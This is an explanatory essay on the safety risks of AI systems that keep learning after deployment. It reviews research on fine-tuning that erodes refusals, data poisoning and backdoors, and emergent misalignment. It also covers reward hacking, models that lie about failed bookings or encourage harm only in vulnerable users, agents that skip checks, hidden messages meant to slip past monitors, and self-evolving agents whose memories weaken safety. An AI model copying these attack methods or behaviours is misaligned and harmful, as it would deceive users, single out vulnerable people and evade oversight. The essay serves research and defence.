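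Frequent updates also give faults more chances to get past the tests. If one update in 100 introduced a serious fault and the tests caught nine in ten of those faults, a company with four releases a year would let one through every 250 years on average. With 1,750 releases a year, or about one every five hours, it would let through nearly two a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a five-hour update is probably less likely to introduce a serious fault than a whole new model. But each new checkpoint starts from the last, so it may inherit whatever faults the tests missed.

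Learning after deployment also makes it unclear which version of a model a model card describes. A name like GPT-4-0613 refers to one fixed version. Barez asks whether a model that keeps learning becomes a new version after a million interactions, or ten million, and sees no natural boundary. The lack of a boundary is also a problem for any law that has to define when a product has changed.

### When the tests become part of the training

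Repeating the same tests could make them less informative. Chan and Barez both warn that a model that learns from everything it encounters may learn from its evaluations too and get better at passing them without getting safer.

A model that keeps learning can learn from the tests themselves. Engineers can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the tests can still affect the model indirectly. If engineers discard every checkpoint that fails a fixed set of tests, they select for models that pass those tests, including any that behave well only when tested.

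Chan thinks more reinforcement learning, the usual remedy for bad behaviour, is too large and expensive to repeat. This is too strong as a general claim, since Cursor does a round of reinforcement learning for every checkpoint. But those rounds aim to improve coding, and full safety training for a general-purpose model is a much larger job. Subramani and Arike suggest a short daily session of character training before the model goes back into service.

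Some checks might still work on a model that keeps learning. One is a classifier that examines inputs and outputs while people use the system. Another, called metamorphic testing, checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Testers can check this even after the laws change, because they compare the car's responses with each other instead of with a fixed list of right answers. They could also ask a chatbot the same risky question in formal and casual language, which might expose a model that is careful only with testers. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

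In an updated version of the talk, given at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026, Chan keeps this diagnosis but is more hopeful about some of the technology. She now says catastrophic forgetting is less of an issue in large models, which should help them keep their safety training. She also reports that probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, perform about as well as classifiers built from language models with a fraction of the computation. The brain offers a possible design for safer learning, because it absorbs new information quickly only when that information fits what it already knows.

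Monitors that check a system during use can also go out of date. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note that developers tune their monitors on the released version. After the system has learned for a while, these monitors may flag inputs it now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure. Probes, which monitor a model's internal activity, may be especially vulnerable, since a weight update can change what that activity means.

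### Relearning what the developer left out

Some developers try to make a model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its pre-training data, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data keeps a model from learning dangerous information. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

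The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the team supplied it in the context window. None of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined further training with retrieved documents.

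A frozen model can already look up information that its developer left out of the training data, but Subramani and Arike argue that it can process only a limited amount at once. A continual learner could keep what it read and build on it, so they expect filtering training data to become much less useful. They also worry that a developer might keep information about safeguards, such as descriptions of its monitoring systems, out of the training data, only for the model to find it while working on the company's code.

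How soon a model would relearn filtered knowledge depends on how often it encountered the subject. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update. If a general-purpose model learned from one billion tokens every five hours, and one token in 1,000 came from text about biological threats, it would see 300 million such tokens in about two months. If the share were one in 100,000, reaching that total would take 17 years.

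These figures can't be used to predict when the safeguard would fail. The experiment did not establish that it fails at 300 million tokens, and the researchers used text that contained the missing knowledge. Most users who ask dangerous questions don't know the answers, so a model would learn little from them. The danger comes from documents the model reads while working and from people who deliberately teach it.

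### Harmful lessons, one at a time

When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer typically uploads a complete dataset, and the company can filter all of it before training starts. A model that keeps learning after deployment receives its training data piece by piece, so the company cannot filter the whole set in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring, each of which slightly shifts what the model will do.

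Such an attack is hard to detect because the evidence is spread across many requests. Suppose attackers are twice as likely as students to send a particular kind of request, and the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 10,000. One request raises them to 1 to 5,000, which no company would act on. If each request counts as independent evidence, 20 of them raise the odds to about 105 to 1. A filter that checks all 20 together should therefore stop the attack, but one that checks each separately would let them all through.

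The company could add up the evidence of an attack for each account, but if the learning is shared between users, the attacker could get around this by opening 20 accounts and sending one request from each. If the learning is private, the attacker can corrupt only their own copy, though they may still be able to do harm with it. Researchers can test how many lessons an attack would need by experimenting with poisoned data.

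This is easier to defend against when the updates are text. A filter can examine both the note the agent saved and the conversation that led to it, and someone can later read the 20 notes together.

### Why testers can't easily reproduce months of memory

Automated tools such as Petri can put a model through thousands of test scenarios before release, but the version customers rely on six months later may have many memories from use that the tested model lacked.

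Testers could load artificial memories before the test, but in a post for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that even a memory bank of the right size may lack the chain of causes that produces a real one. For example, a coding agent might note in January that a set of automated checks often fails for no good reason, then read the note in February and skip the checks. In March it might record that skipping them has caused no trouble, and by April it might skip other checks too. The March note would exist only because of what the agent did in February, and a tester inventing memories in advance would have no particular reason to write it.

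In real use, an agent also selects its memories, keeping some notes, rewriting others and ignoring the rest. To reproduce that, testers would have to run the system for months, on a scale that may far exceed their budget.

Even the order of events could matter. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole histories of interaction that vary, for example, in repetition, the order in which a user reveals information, and the pauses between sessions. Twenty events can occur in about 2.4 billion billion orders, so testers can only sample them. Simulated users would let testers sample more, but if a simulated user becomes dependent on a chatbot, that is not evidence that a person would.

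A short trial could also be misleading. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model kept consolidating an agent's text memory. The memory was useful at first, so a short test would have shown a benefit, but as consolidation continued, the agent eventually did worse than it had with no memory.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test the system, and using the results to train a program that predicts how a deployed system's behaviour will develop. They acknowledge two possible obstacles. Tiny differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, as in weather forecasting, or the system might have a stable bad state that none of the simulations reached. Even a large number of well-behaved simulations can't rule out either problem, though a single example would prove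 it exists.

Developers could repeat their audits during deployment, but Mallen notes that the auditing team may by then be busy with the next model. They could also test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. Subramani and Arike are cautiously optimistic that this will be enough if the learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded. Methods for supervising models that developers do not trust may also become less effective, depending on how the learning works.

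### Tracing what went wrong

When a frozen model causes harm, investigators can run the same weights on the same input and look for the failure. If the model keeps learning after release, they need the weights and memory it had at the time. If nobody saved these, investigators can't rerun the system that caused the harm.

Barez points out that even a complete record may not show whether a harmful answer came from the original training, something the model learned later, or a combination of the two. He adds that liability rules assume harm can be traced to a decision. There may be no such decision if 10,000 users each nudged the model slightly towards the harmful answer.

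Readable memory helps investigators only when a particular entry caused the harm. In the experiment on consolidated memory, the harm depended on how much the system had written, not on any single bad entry, so investigators could have read every note without finding one to delete.

### What learning in use might improve

Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. Subramani and Arike suggest that readable memories would give monitors something to inspect besides an agent's reasoning and actions. A reader of their post adds that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better guide to its values than what it says, because it is harder to fake.

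This benefit depends almost entirely on text updates, although some kinds of stored neural activity may match a piece of text closely enough to be interpretable. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* also predicts that most problems with lost last-mover advantage would be "greatly alleviated" if the weights stayed fixed during deployment.

But if 1,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of notes per task, they would produce ten million tokens a day. That is far more than a safety team could read, so another AI system would have to read most of it. Reading a note also doesn't establish that it is still correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that people can audit procedures stored as text, but that no method exists for checking every stored entry against the new situation in which an agent reuses it. Mallen also warns that an agent might hide a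 message in text that looks innocent.

Another possible benefit is that developers could correct faults sooner. If a model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, they could retrain it within hours instead of waiting for the next release. Cursor's engineers did something similar when they changed the reward after catching Composer exploiting it. This benefit doesn't require text updates, and Subramani and Arike think that retraining the weights could be a more robust fix than the common practice of adding a line to the model's standing instructions. They are unsure, however, whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well. Faster correction also helps only with faults that somebody has noticed, and a new weight update can introduce others.

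A system that remembers its actions could give a better account of them. Some developers train models to confess to misconduct, but a model may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning when someone asks about it. A detailed memory would supply the missing information, provided the model reported it honestly. This memory needn't involve weight updates, which could change a model's habits without leaving it any record of why. A model with fixed weights and a complete log of its actions could provide much of the same benefit, and investigators could check its account against the log.

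## Experiments on further training of model weights

Laboratory experiments can test part of the case against continual learning. Researchers take a model that a company has finished training, train it a little more on data they have chosen (fine-tuning), and compare its behaviour before and after. Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same rule as learning from users would. But the training then stops, and the data rarely comes from real users, so applying the results to a model that keeps learning requires further argument. The experiments also provide little evidence about text updates, which don't change the weights.

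### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long out of date, for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, did slightly less damage.

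Deliberately harmful data weakened safety far more efficiently than ordinary requests for help did. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a company can try to filter out harmful examples, which it can hardly do with ordinary requests for help.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, going through them five times. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Two versions of the model that were first given more safety training started at 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised their rates to 59.6% and 85.7%.

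These figures come from a rough form of training that damaged the models generally. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, the original Llama model's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, and no company would release a model that had lost so much ability.

The results for LoRA are more worrying, although they look milder at first. To each frozen grid of original weights, W₀, LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable grids, B and A:

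W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α is a setting that scales the addition, and r, the rank, is the width of the thin grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 32, which Guo and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training on 100 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 2.4%, lower than before training. After 5,000 examples it was 44.8%, while the MMLU score had fallen only to 65.3%. A developer who tested the model's skills but not its refusals would have seen little wrong.

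Each of these experiments used a single dataset. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came closer to continual learning by training three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They used LoRA and made one pass through each dataset. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate was 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, both of which started at about 2% or 3%. The average for the newer but smaller Qwen3-4B was 16.6%.

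| Study | Model | Harmless training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
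| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Four subjects in turn, LoRA | 3.2% | 44.2% (average of four stages) |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Four subjects in turn, LoRA | 2.1% | 36.7% (average of four stages) |

The three teams used different test questions and scoring rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the two LoRA results for Qwen2.5-7B (9.1% and 36.7%) are far enough apart to show that the training recipe matters a lot. The results behind the four-stage averages also varied a good deal from stage to stage, and the averages don't show whether the damage built up steadily or came mostly from one subject. Bach and colleagues deliberately put the general instructions first to make the models less prone to excessive refusal,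 so some of the damage may have come at the start.

In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics alone substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. So the general finding doesn't depend on one odd dataset. But it comes mostly from models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and it is not yet known whether the largest current models lose their refusals as easily.

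### Why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with refusing as the old task and the customer's work as the new one. If that is right, the cause might be conflicting gradients, as in the formula for forgetting given earlier, and an engineer could protect the model by leaving out the training examples that conflict most with refusing.

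Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, then trained Llama on the 100 whose gradients were least similar. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. Selecting examples in these ways reduced the damage to the model's safety, but most of it still occurred.

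A longer version of the formula suggests why:

change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_new · H g_new)

Here g_old and g_new are the gradients for the old and new tasks, η is the step size, and H is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. A model that already refuses reliably is near a minimum of the refusal loss, so its g_old is close to zero and the first term almost disappears, whatever the new data is. The second term remains. An update that moves the weights by 0.1 raises the old loss by only 0.01 in a direction where the curvature is 2, but by 1 where the curvature is 200.

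Guo and colleagues estimated this curvature from the gradients of fixed target answers, which were refusals for harmful requests and correct answers for science questions. For refusals, the curvature was concentrated in a few directions, and its largest value in the final layer grew about 11-fold after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that a model detects harmful requests throughout much of the network, but relies on a narrow pathway near the output to turn detection into refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this pathway.

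The growth in curvature is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradients for a refusal get bigger whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse, so the growth could be an effect of the damage. In another of the paper's experiments, copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing words. But copying at that layer was bound to restore most of the preference, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the output.

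Better evidence comes from how few examples it took to restore the refusals. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the damaged models back to complying with 0% of harmful requests, and models trained on 5,000 harmless examples needed 50. Ten examples could not teach a model from scratch what is dangerous, so the knowledge must have survived.

This is good news for a company that updates its model often, since it could add a short round of safety training each time, but it may not always be so easy. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better. The two experiments differ in the model, the data and whether the safety examples came during or after the harmless training, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

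### Flawed training on one task can spread to others

Emergent misalignment comes closer to a model acquiring bad aims than a loss of refusals does, since a model can stop refusing dangerous questions without acquiring any. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, but also became toxic and behaved badly in answer to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Some of the answers asserted that humans should be enslaved.

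The comparisons matter more than the lurid answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. In the educational case, the model still learned to write vulnerable code, but the conversation gave an innocent reason for it. Without such a reason, the models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would put a vulnerability in someone's program without saying so.

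*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this reading. It identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to a misaligned character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening these patterns made a model behave worse, and weakening them made it behave better. Emergent misalignment also appeared in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. Loss of refusals can't explain the result in that last group, because those models had never been taught to refuse. As with refusals, a small amount of good data reversed the change, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics.

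In a company's ordinary work, though, flawed examples would be scattered among good ones. Two experiments tested the effect of mixing the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports on models trained on misaligned financial, medical and sports data, with and without unrelated chat added. Adding chat slightly reduced the misalignment in some cases but never removed it. The kind of misaligned data mattered much more than whether chat was added.

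The other experiment, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), had a worse result for testers. It trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, and found that such a mixture can hide misalignment until the model meets a context that resembles the bad data. When the standing instructions mentioned coding, the average rate of misaligned answers across all questions rose with the share of insecure code. For some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share, so a tester who relied on one of those could get the trend backwards. Mixing had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1.

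A firm's programmers might keep accepting quick but unsafe code from a model that learns from them, while everyone else uses it for letters and reports. If these results carry over, the model's answers to general questions might stay pleasant while its answers to the programmers do not. But the results may well not carry over. The educational code suggests that an innocent explanation for unsafe code protects a model, and a tired programmer accepting a sloppy fix is an innocent explanation of a sort.

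Reward hacking is the more likely way for a learning system to pick up bad lessons, because the model finds the shortcut itself and the training rewards it, so nobody has to supply bad examples. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues prepared a model with artificial documents, then trained it in coding environments taken from the company's production training. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this training produced strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

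The post that gives this summary also reports its own experiment, which used reinforcement learning alone and had a different outcome. The model learned to cheat in particular contexts and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar ones, but its character didn't get worse in general. It only went after easy reward where it could get it. Perhaps the artificial documents made cheating significant to Anthropic's model. This is a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too, but it is important to check. Cursor has already caught its coding model exploiting its reward in use, and a model that games its score is much less alarming if the habit stays confined to the contexts where it began.

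### Training on approval teaches a model whom to manipulate

In most of these experiments, the model does not influence its training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which it does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

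The experiments used four settings, and the model's behavior changed in all of them within a few rounds. When the booking system failed to provide a ticket, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and complained when it mentioned one. It encouraged users who described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and liked to hear encouragement. It left the drawbacks out of its advice to users who were deciding whether to try something harmful. With users who asked political questions and liked agreement, it agreed with extreme opinions. Its original safety training had ruled out nearly all of this behavior.

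In practice, not every user would reward harmful encouragement, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% did and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by what users said about themselves, and encouraged harmful behaviour almost only in the 2%.

To see why, suppose a user who likes a reply gives it 1 point and a user who dislikes it takes away 1. If the model gives everyone sound advice, 98% of users like the reply and 2% dislike it, so it averages 0.96. If it encourages everyone, it averages −0.96. If it gives each group what that group rewards, it averages 1. The extra 0.04 is a small gain, but nothing in the training discourages this targeting. The ability to distinguish users made a model safer in the earlier example about dangerous chemicals, but here it lets the model single out the people who most need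 protection.

Behaviour this selective is hard to find. Even when a model harmed every vulnerable user, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones, because only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models trained with this 2% also scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity.

Safety training during the loop mostly failed, although it works well for restoring lost refusals. The team replaced up to 75% of the training data with safety examples, but harmful behaviour barely declined in the therapy setting. Benchmark scores still improved, so a company relying on them would have thought the problem was solved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned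 to talk people out of travelling instead.

When the team let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Someone checking its reasoning for malice would usually have found expressions of concern for the user instead. This matters for proposals to monitor a learning system by reading its reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

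An obvious weakness of these experiments is that no real people took part. The simulated users were crude, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the setting where users enjoyed their harmful choices. Conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and preliminary attempts at up to ten made training unstable without making the behaviour noticeably worse. However, the effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. A study by Wen and colleagues from around the same time, which did use people, found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was overly flattering, which is a milder example from a deployed model.

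The mechanism requires only that some users reward behaviour that harms them and that the model can recognise those users. Both seem likely among hundreds of millions of users. It is much less certain how far the mechanism would go outside a simulation, and a company could avoid much of the problem by not training on users' approval.

### A small amount of bad data can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large stream of ordinary data outweighs a few malicious contributions. Working with researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. The training data included documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

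The number of bad documents needed stayed nearly constant across model sizes. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, about 43 times as many as the smallest model's 6 billion, so the share of bad documents that sufficed was about 1/43 as large. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

For continual learning, this means a company can't rely on having many users to protect it. If one training example in a million is malicious, a model that learns from a billion examples will be trained on 1,000 malicious ones. A filter that checks for suspicious proportions would miss them, though one that recognises individual bad examples might not. It is harder to know what happens when the bad examples are spread over a year, with ordinary training in between. The later data could weaken the backdoor, just as it weakens refusals.

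If a backdoor did form, the tests run on each update could easily miss it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to have a backdoor. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, which is close to normal, and to 63.3% with it.

In these cases, somebody could find the problem by inspecting the training data. That doesn't work for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. One model, the teacher, has some trait, such as a strong preference for cats. It generates continuations of number sequences, and the researchers remove everything except the numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it sometimes develops the same trait. This requires both models to share the same base model, so the numbers presumably carry traces of the teacher's weights that affect only closely related models.

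Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. They trained each student model on 10,000 filtered examples and varied the rank of the LoRA weights. When the trait was a fondness for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training at rank 32. The effect faded at much lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When the team removed the prompt after training, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

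That makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it is less reassuring than the title suggests. LoRA is also the cheapest way to give each customer a private set of learned weights. A deployed assistant normally keeps the same standing instructions from day to day, so the contexts would match. And if copies of one model learn from each other's work, they share a base model by definition. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, through a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI hasn't published, so outsiders can't tell whether it used LoRA.

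So far, the traits in these tests have mostly been favourite animals, and the researchers gave the teacher a strong preference. An ordinary agent's work would contain many weaker influences, which might cancel out. Of all the experiments here, this one is the furthest from showing a practical danger, but it weakens the idea that a company could make shared learning safe by reading the data first.

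### From one batch to a long stream

Most of these experiments use a single selected batch of data, while a deployed model would learn from a long, mixed stream. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the risk in deployment.

Longer training probably erodes refusals more. Llama's refusals survived LoRA training on 100 harmless examples but not on 5,000, and Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update to its coding model. The cumulative effect depends on whether successive updates push the weights in the same direction. Suppose each update moves the weights by one unit and there are 1,750 updates in a year, about Cursor's fastest pace. If the directions are random, the updates largely cancel out and the model ends up around 42 units from where it began. If the directions are all the same, it ends up 1,750 units away. Users who dislike refusals would push the weights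 in a fairly consistent direction.

Bach and colleagues add a reason to think that gradual damage could look sudden. They draw on earlier work that describes a model's safety as a basin with steep edges, where the weights can move around inside without much effect. Many small updates might keep the weights inside the basin indefinitely, or might push them over the edge after months of reassuring test results.

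Training on a stream of real traffic could damage safety less than these experiments did, depending on what the stream contains. Bach and colleagues found that the most harmful examples were those with the largest gradients, often short answers that clashed with the model's usual long-winded style. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 such examples from Dolly, its attack success rate rose to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with middling gradients. A model trained on its own successful answers would have to change less than one trained to imitate someone else's. Real traffic would also include correct refusals, if the company keeps them in the training data, and no sensible company would train on the same 100 examples five times.

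A company can automatically test every new version with a few hundred harmful requests, so it would surely notice a jump from 6% to 75% and could easily repair it. The crudest result in this literature is therefore among the less likely to reach customers. These tests might miss behaviour that depends on context, such as misalignment that appears only with users who are programmers, or manipulation of one user in 50. A stream of mixed good and bad data seems more likely than a single bad batch to produce such behaviour, because the good data teaches the model to behave well everywhere except in the contexts the bad data came from.

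The finding that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals is about as well established as any in this field, at least for small and medium-sized models. It is reasonable to expect the same in a model that keeps learning after deployment if its developer takes no precautions. The chance that the damage would exceed what routine safety training can repair is about even, because the favourable evidence on repair comes from single batches and the unfavourable evidence comes from simulated users. For emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since dilution might weaken them or only hide them.

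To settle this, an experiment would have to let a large model learn from real, mixed traffic for months while a frozen copy served similar users, then test both models in the contexts where each had been working. None of the studies here comes close to that. Williams and colleagues explain that repeated deployment to real people is expensive and might be unethical in the settings that matter most.

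## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or code

An agent can change a great deal while its weights stay fixed, by saving lessons from past jobs, writing new tools or rearranging the steps it works through. Several research teams have measured how agents behave before and after such changes. Their results cover text updates, for which the fine-tuning experiments provide little evidence.

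### Four parts of an agent that can go wrong

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that causes unintended harm "misevolution". They used published self-improvement methods to let agents change their model, memory, tools or workflow.

Only the model path alters weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and trains on its own attempts to solve them. AgentGen has a model generate practice environments and planning tasks. SEAgent, which operates a computer, works out where its recent attempts failed and practises those parts. All the models gave fewer safe answers on standard tests after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two Absolute-Zero models checked every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. SEAgent began to carry out harmful instructions that it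 had earlier refused, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which have not had the usual safety training and so had less safety behaviour to lose. But AgentGen's starting model had received that training, and its safety declined too. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original rate. The model recovered much less than those in the experiments where ten safety examples restored a damaged model's refusals.

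The memory and workflow paths left the weights alone, and the changes were larger than many people would expect from a frozen model:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Attack succeeds | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
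| Memory of customer feedback | Acts against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% (average) | 51.4% (average) |
| Workflow | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeds | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the first memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B practiced on real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies based on its attempts. When the team put those strategies in its context window and asked it for malicious code, its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. In about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor produced a successful attack, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in usable malware.

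Shao and colleagues suspect that notes about fixing bugs weaken refusals because agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it, and a warning that the memories were "for reference only" did help somewhat. Any long text about completing coding tasks might also have the same effect, whatever the agent had learned. Giving the model an equal amount of somebody else's coding advice would distinguish between the two explanations.

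The second memory experiment tested whether an agent would exploit what had earned good feedback. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested did anything unsafe. With them, even GPT-5, the most resistant, often repeated whatever had scored well. The researchers wrote the histories to make the bad choice look successful, so the 71.8% average measures susceptibility, not how often this would happen in practice.

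In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed queries after every tenth round. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but the collapse contrasts with the gradual decline in the weight experiments. A single success may be enough to change how an agent that learns through text behaves.

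### Tools that look useful, and a workflow that looks harmless

Agents that write their own tools can also reuse them in situations where the tools are unsafe. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first did something harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the code as a tool. The second task was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures involved an insecure tool, while in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

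In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet. The team hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, making 371 samples. GPT-4o refused one of them. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 (7.28%), but with a prompt to check whether the project was safe, it refused 69%.

Neither tool experiment is good evidence of drift. An agent that writes insecure code would probably do so on its first day, and one that can't spot malicious software hasn't lost an earlier ability to do so. The danger specific to learning in use is that the agent saves a flawed tool and reuses it in later jobs.

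For the workflow path, a program called AFlow searched for the arrangement of steps that scored best on coding problems. It began with a single step that generated an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three answers and combined them, preferring the most complete one. This is sensible for writing code, but when the request was for malware, the most complete answer was often the most harmful.

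A rough calculation suggests that the refusal rate could fall this far without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse malware requests. If each of three independent attempts had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured rate of 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but a rule that picks any answer over a refusal will lower the refusal rate by itself. Inspecting the model alone would reveal no change, and the rule would look like an ordinary quality check to anyone reading the workflow.

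### Experience that outweighs training

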